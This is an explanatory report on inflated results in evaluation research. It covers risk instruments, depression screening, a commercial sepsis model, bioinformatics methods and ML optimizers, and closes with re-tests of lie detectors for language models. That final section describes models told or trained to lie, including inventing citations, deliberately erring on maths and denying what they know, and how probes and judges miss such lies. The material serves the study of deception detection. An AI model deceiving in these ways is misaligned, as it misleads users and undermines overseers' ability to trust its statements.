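A bigger problem is that the two groups covered different mixes of instruments. The diagnostic studies in the previous section compared evaluations of the same test, but Singh and colleagues had too few designer samples to do this for each instrument. Three of the 12 designer samples came from an instrument for domestic violence that had only one independent sample. The independent group included 21 samples for the Psychopathy Checklist, a personality measure that was not designed to predict violence, and the designer group had none.

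Structured judgement instruments also did better than actuarial ones in independent studies, and they made up half of the designer samples but only 28 per cent of the independent ones. Analysing the two types separately removes that distortion.

| | Designers' studies (DOR) | Independent studies (DOR) | Ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial instruments | 5.38 | 2.56 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Structured clinical judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 | 1.7 | 0.26 |

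Neither difference is significant on its own. Weighting the two regression coefficients by their precision gives a combined RDOR of about 2.0, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.0. The estimate has hardly changed, but the evidence that it exceeds 1 is now marginal.

Other checks also gave mixed results. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of offence and the age and ethnicity of the sample, the coefficient rose to 1.02 and the p-value to 0.08. The effect stayed significant when they adjusted for measures of study quality one at a time. It weakened when they counted translators of an instrument as designers (DORs of 4.45 and 3.04, p = 0.13).

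They also drew the doubtful conclusion that the effect was specific to peer-reviewed journals, which would suggest that publication causes it. Only two designer samples came from outside journals, both from conferences, and their average DOR was even higher, at 8.73 compared with 3.07 for independent work. The regression coefficient for that comparison has the opposite sign, which may be a mistake in the paper.

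The authorship effect was least robust to a change of threshold. When the researchers counted only people rated high risk as positive, the RDOR fell to about 1.4 and was no longer significant (p = 0.31). This may help explain the disagreement with the earlier analyses. If the DOR were the same at every threshold, values of 6.22 and 3.08 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.68, a gap Harris and Guy could hardly have missed. An advantage found mainly at one threshold would change the AUROC less.

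None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among the authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures. Some authors may have made disclosures that the journals left out. Missing disclosures make it harder for readers to know which results to check, but they don't show that the results are wrong.

### The same comparison for a depression questionnaire

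In *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem of mixed instruments by studying only the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that screens for depression. It can be scored with an algorithm based on psychiatric diagnostic criteria or as a simple total with a cut-off of 10. The reference standard was a structured diagnostic interview.

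| Scoring method | Developers' group | Independent group | Ratio of DORs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 7 studies, DOR 64.4 | 20 studies, DOR 15.1 | 4.3 |
| Total of 10 or more | 5 studies, DOR 49.3 | 26 studies, DOR 25.0 | 2.0 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Almost all of the gap was in sensitivity. With the algorithm, specificity was 94 per cent in both groups, but sensitivity was 77 per cent in the developers' group and 48 per cent in the independent group. A clinic that trusted the higher figure would expect to miss about a quarter of its depressed patients but might miss about half.

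The developers' group also included studies that acknowledged help from the developers or funding from Pfizer, which had paid to develop the questionnaire, and one study by a researcher who had earlier published with a developer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of closeness to the developers, and the effect of authorship alone could be larger or smaller.

Manea and colleagues looked for other differences between the groups. Nearly all the studies in the developers' group used the same diagnostic interview, widely regarded as the best available, while the independent studies used several. But the gap remained significant when the team included only studies that used that interview. It also remained when they included only English versions and adequate translations.

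The team could not rule out every alternative explanation for the gap. In the algorithm comparison, six of the seven studies in the developers' group held the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire, compared with 14 of the 20 independent studies. During a longer delay, people can recover or become depressed, which makes an accurate questionnaire look wrong. The team concluded that they could neither establish an allegiance effect nor rule one out. The cause does seem uncertain, but the gap itself is hard to doubt, at least for the algorithm.

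### Are designers biased, or just better at using their instruments?

In *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, a commentary on the study by Blair and colleagues, Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) point out that an instrument's designers may get better results because they know it better. They may gather fuller information, score people more accurately, and work harder to stop raters' standards from drifting during a long study. In that case the designers' results would be correct, and other researchers' results would reflect poor use of the instrument.

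Some designers accept this explanation. Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) examined the Level of Service instruments, a family of risk assessments that Andrews and Bonta helped create. They found higher validity in studies by researchers with an allegiance to the instruments, and hypothesised that these studies implemented the instruments more faithfully and had more support from the agencies using them. They reported the effect openly, but they also had an interest in an explanation that favours their instruments.

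There is some evidence that instruments perform worse in ordinary use. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed instruments for a related purpose. In research settings, agreement between raters ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the two studies in a field setting found values between 0.47 and 0.80. Raters who disagree that much can't all be right, so their ratings must be less accurate too.

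Lilienfeld and Jones suggest distinguishing the explanations by checking whether the effect is larger for instruments that leave more to the user's judgement. It should be if skill in using the instrument causes the effect. Otherwise, the effect more likely arises when researchers analyse and report their data. In the figures from Singh and colleagues, the ratio was 1.7 for structured clinical judgement and 2.1 for actuarial instruments, the opposite of what we would expect if skill caused the effect. But the difference between the two log ratios is about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.7, which is far too uncertain to settle the question.

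Singh and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same pattern. They argue that actuarial instruments have strict protocols and that small departures can change the result considerably, so the designers' care might matter more with these instruments. The comparison isn't much of a test of the skill explanation if a larger effect for either type of instrument can support it.

They also found no sign that raters' training or agreement between raters explained the effect, which is some evidence against the skill explanation. However, only 37 of the 104 samples came with a report of training, and 56 with a measure of agreement. All 56 had acceptable agreement, so there was little variation for a regression to analyze.

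The PHQ-9 is in one respect a better test of the skill explanation, because patients usually fill it in themselves and the scoring is mechanical. A designer's skill at interviewing or rating therefore can't raise its sensitivity from 48 to 77 per cent. Only skill at running a study might do so, and the developers' group did have better translations and shorter delays.

The evidence that reporting is biased is also indirect. Lilienfeld and Jones cite a study of medical trials in which about 20 per cent of measured outcomes were missing from the published reports. The missing outcomes were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among researchers who insisted that they had reported everything, 32 per cent had mentioned an outcome in their methods section but given no result for it. Lilienfeld and Jones also describe people's habit of rechecking their data when a result disappoints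 them but not when it pleases them, which resembles the unequal debugging in the previous section.

If journals reject disappointing studies no matter who wrote them, designers gain no special advantage. Unpublished studies would create an authorship effect only if designers were more reluctant than others to submit disappointing results.

The results from Singh and colleagues contain a possible sign of this kind of filtering. The DORs in independent studies varied far more than chance would produce, but those in designers' studies varied slightly less than sampling error alone would produce. Discarding disappointing results would have that effect. But variation this small would arise by chance about one time in 20, and consistent use of the instruments would also keep the results close together.

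Motives can also influence scoring. In one experiment, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, on two well-established instruments. The experiment shows that a structured instrument doesn't stop experts from scoring in line with their interests. It doesn't demonstrate an authorship effect, because the experts' loyalty was to a side in court rather than to an instrument.

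A cleaner test would give the same case files to designers and to equally trained outsiders, hide the outcomes from both, and publish every result. If the designers still predicted better, skill would be the likely reason. The existing evidence suggests that designers' studies report roughly twice the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of independent studies, but it does not show how much of that gap is bias. The cause may not matter much to a hospital deciding whether to use an instrument. Its staff are not the designers, so the independent figure is the better forecast whether the gap comes from skill or bias.

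### Comparing famous findings with later evidence

Another way to measure the bias is to follow a claim over time. Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011), in *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers*, took 35 highly cited reports that linked a biomarker, such as a gene variant or a substance in the blood, to the risk of a disease. The effect was smaller than in the highly cited report in 29 of 35 later meta-analyses of the same links, and in 30 of 35 comparisons with the largest study of each link.

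If errors in the original papers were equally likely to go either way, we would expect about half of the original figures to exceed the later estimates. A meta-analysis often includes the original paper, which brings the two figures closer and hides part of the decline.

However, Ioannidis and Panagiotou selected papers with more than 400 citations, and striking results attract citations. The most striking of many estimates, like the best score among several variants, tends to shrink in later work even if every team reported all its data honestly. The study therefore measures how much to discount a famous finding. A little-noticed paper that introduces a method may need a smaller discount.

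### Looking for missing small studies

Researchers can also look for signs of bias within a single meta-analysis. Small studies have larger random errors, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average, while the results of large studies should stay close to it. On a graph of results against study size, the points should form a funnel. If the small studies mostly lie on the favourable side, small studies with poor results may have gone unpublished.

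The usual statistical tests for a lopsided funnel plot work badly for studies of diagnostic accuracy, as Deeks and colleagues found by simulation in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects* (2005). Those tests use the standard error of the log diagnostic odds ratio to measure how much information a study contains, but this standard error depends on the diagnostic test's accuracy as well as the study's size. With 100 people in each group, it is 0.31 if the diagnostic test gets 70 per cent of each group right, 0.47 at 90 per cent and 1.42 at 99 per cent. Highly accurate results therefore look as if they came from small studies, and the statistical tests can indicate bias when no studies are missing.

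Researchers avoid this problem by using the effective sample size, which depends only on the number of people in each group. With n₁ cases and n₂ non-cases, it is 4n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). A study with 100 of each has an effective sample size of 200, but one with 10 cases and 990 non-cases has an effective sample size of only about 40, because 10 cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Researchers then check whether the log DOR rises as the effective sample size falls.

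This test gives few false alarms, but it has little power when accuracy varies between studies for other reasons, as it usually does. Even a clear result may not indicate publication bias, because small studies are often early ones with patients who are easy to diagnose, and they might report higher accuracy even if every study were published. The test cannot detect a bias that large and small studies share. It also needs a fair number of studies. Manea and colleagues could not use such tests on the PHQ-9 because they had fewer than ten studies from the developers' group.

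Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 studies of instruments that inform decisions about sentencing and supervision. Small studies and studies by the instruments' developers typically reported higher AUROCs. But the highest AUROC for Static-99, an instrument for sexual offenders, came from a small study involving its developers, and there were too few comparable studies to separate the effects of study size and developer involvement by regression. A conventional test of funnel asymmetry found no clear sign of publication bias (p = 0.47).

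Fazel also co-wrote the 2013 study of authorship effects, and he has designed instruments himself. The 2022 review mentions one of them, OxRec, as an example of a better-quality tool, with an AUROC of 0.76. That figure comes from the paper in which Fazel and others introduced OxRec, so by the review's own standard it needs independent confirmation.

### Testing a commercial model in a new hospital

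External validation tests a finished model or instrument on people whose data were not used to develop it. Fazel and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in independent external validations with more than 500 people. Two of the 11 instruments in the review had been validated only by their developers.

A well-known medical example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, supplied hospitals with the model, which continually estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

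Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model detected 843 of these cases. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, so about one alert in eight was correct. The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) was 2.4, lower than the average for violence risk instruments in independent evaluations.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. The low threshold could explain the many false alarms, but a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, but it also implies that a hospital that doesn't tune the model should not expect the accuracy Epic reported.

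Some of the gap may arise because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. The study covers one hospital system and tests no competing model, so it is evidence that the model's reported score was inflated, but it doesn't show whether any reported advantage over other models was inflated too. The results also describe an older version of the model. In 2022 Epic overhauled it, changed its definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

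## Do new data-analysis methods keep their lead in later comparisons?

The sepsis study included no competing model, so it couldn't show whether a new method's lead lasts. Buchka and colleagues tested this directly for one class of bioinformatic methods. They recorded which of two methods performed better in the paper that introduced the newer one, and which performed better when other researchers later compared the same two.

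### Following the same pairs of methods

The methods all clean up raw data from one type of laboratory chip, which measures a chemical marking of DNA at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this and published many comparisons of them.

Buchka and colleagues counted a later comparison as neutral if its authors had developed neither method in the pair, even if they were introducing a third method.

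Because the win rates cover the same pairs of methods in the introducing papers and the neutral studies, the choice of competitors can't explain a difference between them. Without this matching, if introducing papers picked weak old methods as competitors and neutral studies picked strong ones, new methods would win less often in the neutral studies even if every paper were accurate.

The team found 27 relevant papers and counted the results in two ways. The first used each paper's overall ranking, and the second treated each test within a paper as a separate comparison. Ties counted as half a win.

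| What was counted | Pairs | Newer method's wins in introducing papers | Newer method's wins in neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 19 | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests | 28 | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

If the new methods were only as good as the others, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons. They won 64.3 per cent, which suggests real progress, but they won 94.7 per cent in the papers that introduced them, which suggests optimistic bias. Their lead over an even split was 45 percentage points in the introducing papers and 14 in the neutral comparisons. In the second row, it fell from 33 points to 11, so by either count about a third of the apparent advantage remained.

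The second row also shows that authors report more losses than their overall rankings suggest. Their own methods lost about one test in six. Readers can sometimes learn a new method's weaknesses from the paper that introduces it.

### How much the win rates can support

Buchka and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because the comparisons are not independent. A paper that tests its new method against three older ones can supply three comparisons, and one unusual data set could skew all three. If the comparisons were independent, a method with a 64.3 per cent chance of winning each one would win at least 18 out of 19 only about one time in 400, and new methods no better than the old ones would score at least 49.5 out of 77 roughly one time in 100. If the dependence left only a third as much information, both probabilities would rise to around 7 per cent. The bias and the progress are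 both plausible readings of the data, but both are less certain than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the newer method and expected them to be optimistic. Some results appeared only in hard-to-read graphs, so this expectation could have affected the coding. The team did not search the literature systematically, assess the quality of the papers, or check the long author lists for overlaps. If some supposedly neutral authors had links to the newer method, the true gap is probably wider.

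A method can also change between papers, because developers release new versions of their software and researchers combine the method with different optional steps. These changes add noise to the comparison, but the team saw no reason for them to bias it in either direction.

Win rates don't measure the size of a lead, and when methods are close, a small change in scores can change the winner. Suppose measured leads in AUROC have a standard deviation of 0.028, as in the earlier example of two detectors. A method with an average lead of 0.010 would then win 64 per cent of the time, and one with an average lead of 0.046 would win 95 per cent of the time. Inflating the average lead by less than 0.04 would be enough to explain the whole gap between the two win rates.

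The gap also doesn't show that authors reported their results selectively, since journals that publish only wins would produce one too.

In the survey of classification papers by Boulesteix and colleagues, no new method came out worse in its own paper, but many authors claimed only that their method was about as accurate as existing ones. The team sorted the conclusions about new methods into three groups of similar size, the first slightly larger than the others: the new method was more accurate in general, it was about as accurate but had some other advantage (such as speed), or it was about as accurate with no particular advantage. A later tie in accuracy would not contradict the conclusions in the last two groups. The team acknowledges that the sorting was subjective.

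The typical comparison in that survey used only about five data sets, which the team considered too few because the best method often changes from one data set to another. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, a 2025 paper, argues that a new method's evaluation in the paper that introduces it should nearly always count as provisional, partly because the earlier results needed to plan a strict test don't exist yet.

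### Swapping the test designs of two papers

To find out why new methods do worse in later comparisons, Nießl and colleagues took two pairs of papers, one pair for each of two tasks, and swapped the study designs within each pair.

PINSPlus and NEMO, the methods for the first task, divide cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data. A good grouping should separate patients who survive for different lengths of time. SFMEB and MBCdeg, the methods for the second task, are used to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The team evaluated SFMEB and MBCdeg on simulated data, where the correct answer is known.

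| Method | Result under its own paper's design | Result under the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly best, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 data sets | Fourth and sixth on two measures, among the worst three on another |
| NEMO | Best overall, by a smaller margin | Still ahead of the competing methods, with significant differences in 16 of 34 data sets |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings, best in 5 |
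| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, but failed in some | Worst in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

The PINSPlus result is surprising because the two cancer papers drew on the same public archive and the same three types of molecular data. All ten cancer types in the NEMO paper were also among the 34 in the PINSPlus paper. PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of those ten on the data its own team had prepared, but it was among the worst methods on the survival measures when run on the NEMO team's versions. Nießl and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the two teams had filtered and processed the data.

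SFMEB scored lower under the other design and lost its lead. Its median AUROC was about 0.65, compared with at least 0.72 in every setting of its own paper. The competing methods' scores varied much more between settings, so SFMEB still scored higher where they did badly.

The SFMEB paper also contained an error that favoured its competitors. A default option sometimes made the software report one minus the correct AUROC, which raised only the competing methods' scores. Correcting the error widened SFMEB's lead in the paper. Mistakes in papers that introduce a new method don't always favour that method, although authors may be slower to notice those that do.

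NEMO was the only method that held up. Its authors had taken the data sets, competing methods and criteria from a benchmark they had published the year before, so they had little opportunity to adjust the study design to suit NEMO's results. We would expect this if flexible designs cause the bias, but it is a single case.

Four methods are too few to estimate how often leads disappear. The team also selected papers whose code was public and ran without errors. Authors who publish working code may be more careful than most, so the results may understate the problem.

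### Partiality, skill or a different purpose

Nießl and colleagues can't rule out that some of the four teams adjusted their designs to favour their own methods, but they don't assume this happened. They offer two other explanations for the worse results.

The first is expertise. The developers of PINSPlus might have normalised the NEMO data before using their method, or chosen different settings. Nießl and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers and fixed them before seeing any results. This kept them from favouring one method but may have left some methods poorly adapted to the new data.

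The second is that the methods may have had different purposes. The PINSPlus paper judged groupings only by survival, while the NEMO paper also checked whether they matched clinical features such as the spread of the tumour. Some of the SFMEB simulations had only one sample in each group, and the MBCdeg paper never claimed that its method was suitable for such data. A poor result outside a method's intended use doesn't refute a claim about that use, but papers often don't state the intended use clearly.

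Expertise could explain much of the gap that Buchka and colleagues found. When a team introduces method B and compares it with an older method A, experts run B and outsiders run A. In a neutral comparison, outsiders run both, so B's lead could shrink even if nobody favoured B. B's original score may be accurate for expert users, but its lead may still be inflated, because A's developers might have got better results from A too.

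As with the authorship effect in forensic psychology, the cause matters less to users than the results they can expect to get themselves. Nießl and colleagues suggest that tests by non-experts may therefore be even more important than tests by experts.

### Weak baselines in machine learning

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited machine-learning methods derived from SMOTE, a 2002 technique for training classifiers when one class is rare. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class by mixing the features of real ones. In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods beat SMOTE in 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, close to the 83.2 per cent for separate tests of the DNA methods.

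The audit gives no neutral win rate for the same pairs, but it reviews independent studies in which the gains from this kind of technique shrank once researchers used a strong classifier and tuned its decision threshold. Intharah and colleagues found no good evidence that the newer methods beat these simple remedies. A method that keeps its lead over SMOTE may still not be worth using if SMOTE was the wrong baseline. The audit covers a hand-picked set of mostly influential papers, and AI agents extracted much of the data using the authors' rules, with checks on the results.

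McGreivy and Hakim (2024) had earlier examined weak baselines in more detail in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They reviewed attempts to use neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids and related systems. Standard numerical solvers already do this, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. Of 82 papers that compared the two, 76 claimed that the network did better and four claimed that it did worse.

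McGreivy and Hakim checked those 76 papers against two rules. The first was to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can trade accuracy for speed. For a typical two-dimensional problem, a grid eight times coarser in each direction also allows time steps eight times longer, which cuts the work by a factor of 512. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse solution but researchers time it against the fine one, most of its apparent speed advantage comes from accepting lower accuracy. The second rule was to compare against an efficient solver for the problem.

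Of the 76 papers, 60 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 had a strong baseline. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains. The two reviewers judged for themselves which solvers were efficient, but they passed a paper when they were unsure.

The reviewers then repeated the comparisons from ten papers using stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed the network in seven. In one case, a network that had appeared 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. In another, an 80-fold advantage became a slight disadvantage. The most cited paper had reported a 1,000-fold gain, and its network was still seven times faster than the stronger baseline. The re-tests changed the baseline but not the network, so they test whether weak baselines had inflated the reported leads. The ten papers were not a random sample, because the reviewers concentrated on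 highly cited work on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where efficient standard solvers are probably easiest to apply.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for unreported failures. They took 60 papers on a type of neural network that is generally slower than standard solvers, and they argue that the papers' authors believed it was slower. Only five of the papers mentioned the comparison with standard solvers in the abstract, and only seven mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers claiming that a network did better, 61 mentioned it in the abstract. A paper could enter the group of 76 only by making such a comparison, so the contrast is less informative than it looks. The figure for the 60 is still strikingly low, although some of those authors may have had goals other than speed.

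### Faster ways to train language models

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW, and researchers have introduced alternatives in many papers, describing them as 1.4 to 2 times faster. A speedup of 2 means AdamW would need twice as much training to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's prediction error.

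Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smaller models by changing one setting at a time until no change gave a worthwhile improvement. For the largest, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

Poor tuning of the baseline, AdamW, was a large part of the problem. Several of the papers introducing new optimizers had used the same published recipe for it. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned version of it.

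| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Re-measured on models up to about 500 million parameters | Re-measured at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average for its type | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average for its type | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup | not tested |

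The claim for Soap came closest to the re-measured figure, and Wen and colleagues note that Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than normal. The re-test found that Sophia gave no benefit, and three of the four researchers who ran it had helped to develop Sophia, so they had no obvious motive to reach that result.

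Most of the alternatives still beat AdamW by a small margin, so here too there are signs of both progress and inflated leads. A re-evaluation in 2021 had already found that unequal tuning could account for most claimed speedups. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still warns about weak baselines. It adds that settings chosen for AdamW can also put a new optimizer at a disadvantage.

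Neutral comparisons can also disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also involved extensive tuning, but Mars did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues found the reverse, and they think the main reason for the difference is that the other study's most thoroughly tuned experiments processed much less text between updates to the model, which favours optimizers like Mars.

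Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the finding that the speedup shrinks as models grow. They derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's settings to model size. With those rules, Muon and Soap stayed close to 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly. They suggest that earlier studies probably disagreed because of poorly chosen settings for larger models. They did not introduce Muon or Soap, but they introduced some of the scaling rules, which look more valuable if the speedup lasts.

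Small errors in tuning matter because loss falls very slowly as computing power increases. In one estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. By that formula, a 2 per cent change in loss changes the estimated computing power by about 40 per cent, and the difference between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 1.4 corresponds to only about 1.2 per cent in loss. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the loss was within about 0.003 of the best they found. That check did not cover Muon, so slightly poor settings could have hidden part of Muon's advantage.

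Both teams put Muon's advantage at no more than a factor of about 1.4, so the claimed factor of 2 looks inflated whichever team is right about larger models. It is still unclear how much of this lead remains as models grow, and neither team tested a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

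## What did re-tests of lie detectors for language models find?

To re-test a lie detector, researchers first have to establish which of a model's statements were lies, whereas they can measure an optimizer's effect directly because the training software computes the loss. Cooney and colleagues reran one published detector, tested it and another older detector on new models, checked what some of those models seemed to believe, and introduced their own detector.

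### How the detectors work

Most lie detectors for language models use the model's internal activations, its answers to further questions, or the reasoning it writes before replying.

The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025 reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). They told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They then trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The training data includes the activations for "The blue whale is the" but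 not for the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. To score a reply, the probe scores its tokens and averages the results.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector that needs no access to activations. It follows a suspect answer with 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and resets the conversation after each one. A logistic regression turns the 48 answers into a probability that the original answer was a lie. A more sensitive version uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shift even when the answer stays the same.

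They trained this classifier only on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which they told to lie about facts. Its AUROC averaged above 0.99 on new topics and was between 0.94 and 1.0 on four versions of an older model that they had trained to lie. It fell to 0.76 for lies a model told in order to achieve a goal, for example while playing a salesperson. When a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, though the log-probability version of the classifier reached 0.74. They reported these failures openly and warned that some settings would need a different threshold, which researchers can't choose without labelled examples.

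The third kind of detector is a second language model that reads the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write before they reply. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as this judge. They did not show it any instructions telling the model to lie. They asked it to rate its confidence that the model had lied on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted 8 or more as a detection. The judge needs no training, but it depends on the reasoning being readable and faithful to what the model is doing.

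### A threshold set on tokens instead of replies

When Cooney and colleagues corrected how the activation probe's threshold was chosen, its true-positive rate fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. Researchers set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary replies that they assume are honest. The method as described averages the probe's scores over each reply and sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of these averages exceed it. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the individual token scores exceeded it. The re-testers could reproduce the original figure only by pooling the tokens in the same way.

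The probe caught fewer lies after the correction, so the pooled threshold must have been too low. We might expect the opposite, because scores for single tokens usually vary more than averages do, which would make the pooled threshold too high and the original figure too low. The paper doesn't explain the result, but differences in reply length could. Suppose 98 of 100 honest replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, and the other two have five tokens each and high scores. The two short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, too few to affect a threshold based on tokens, so the probe wrongly flags both. A threshold based on replies has to be higher, so that the probe flags only one reply in 100. If something like this happened, the original figure was a correct count of the lies caught, but at a false-positive rate above the stated 1 per cent.

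Out of 1,000 lies, the corrected probe would miss 268 instead of 40. Cooney and colleagues give no AUROC for the reproduction, but it can't have changed, because the correction affects only the threshold, not the scores. The correction therefore wouldn't affect a developer who used the probe only to decide which replies to review first.

The corrected figure covers only one of the original test sets, in which the model plays a role. The re-testers report no response from the original team, though they thank one member, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback. Chughtai also co-wrote Smith and colleagues' critique of deception detectors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

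### Models told to lie

To test the detectors on new lies, Cooney and colleagues asked trivia questions of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, with motives ranging from pressure to direct instruction. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is some evidence that it knew the truth when it lied.

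They retrained every detector except the judge for each model, and tuned it on separate questions. They also tried training the activation probe on more varied data and using activations in the follow-up classifier, but neither change improved the median result. They therefore put more work into the older detectors than researchers often put into competing methods.

The re-testers' own detector is also a probe. They ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and apply the probe to the model's activations when it answers yes or no. The probe's training examples include honest answers, lies followed by a confession, and lies followed by a denial.

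The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had similar median balanced accuracies: 0.84 for the activation probe, 0.82 for the new probe and 0.81 for the follow-up classifier. The judge's median was about 0.95. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The judge was close to chance on some older models, including Llama 3.3 70B, where its balanced accuracy was 0.53. These models don't write out separate reasoning, so the judge had little text to assess. The activation probe and the follow-up classifier both reached 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B. The judge did better than these older detectors on recent models, so the result of a comparison depends on which models it includes.

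On this kind of lie, then, the older methods held up fairly well.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 model organisms, based on seven designs and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. One design invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions asked in English, and two others assume the user is a woman or a man but deny knowing the user's gender. To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the secret, collected replies from a model that followed the prompt, and had another model edit them lightly. They then trained the original model on these replies without the prompt. The test asked each model organism about its secret and, as a control, about things it did not do.

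| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| New "did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The table gives medians. The medians for models told to lie don't quite match the paper's separate results for the two Qwen models, on which the new probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 and the follow-up classifier scored 0.76 and 0.80. By the separate results, the new probe's accuracy fell more than in the table and the follow-up classifier's fell less, but both drops are still large.

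The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. If the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, which suggests that the threshold was badly placed. The re-testers set it using ordinary replies, and a threshold that suits those may not suit replies about a model's secrets.

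The new probe's lead also depends on the measure. It had the best balanced accuracy of the detectors that don't read the chain of thought, but it tied with the older probe on AUROC. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from a better-placed threshold, not from separating lies from honest answers better. The probe's designers ran the comparison themselves, so someone else needs to confirm the lead.

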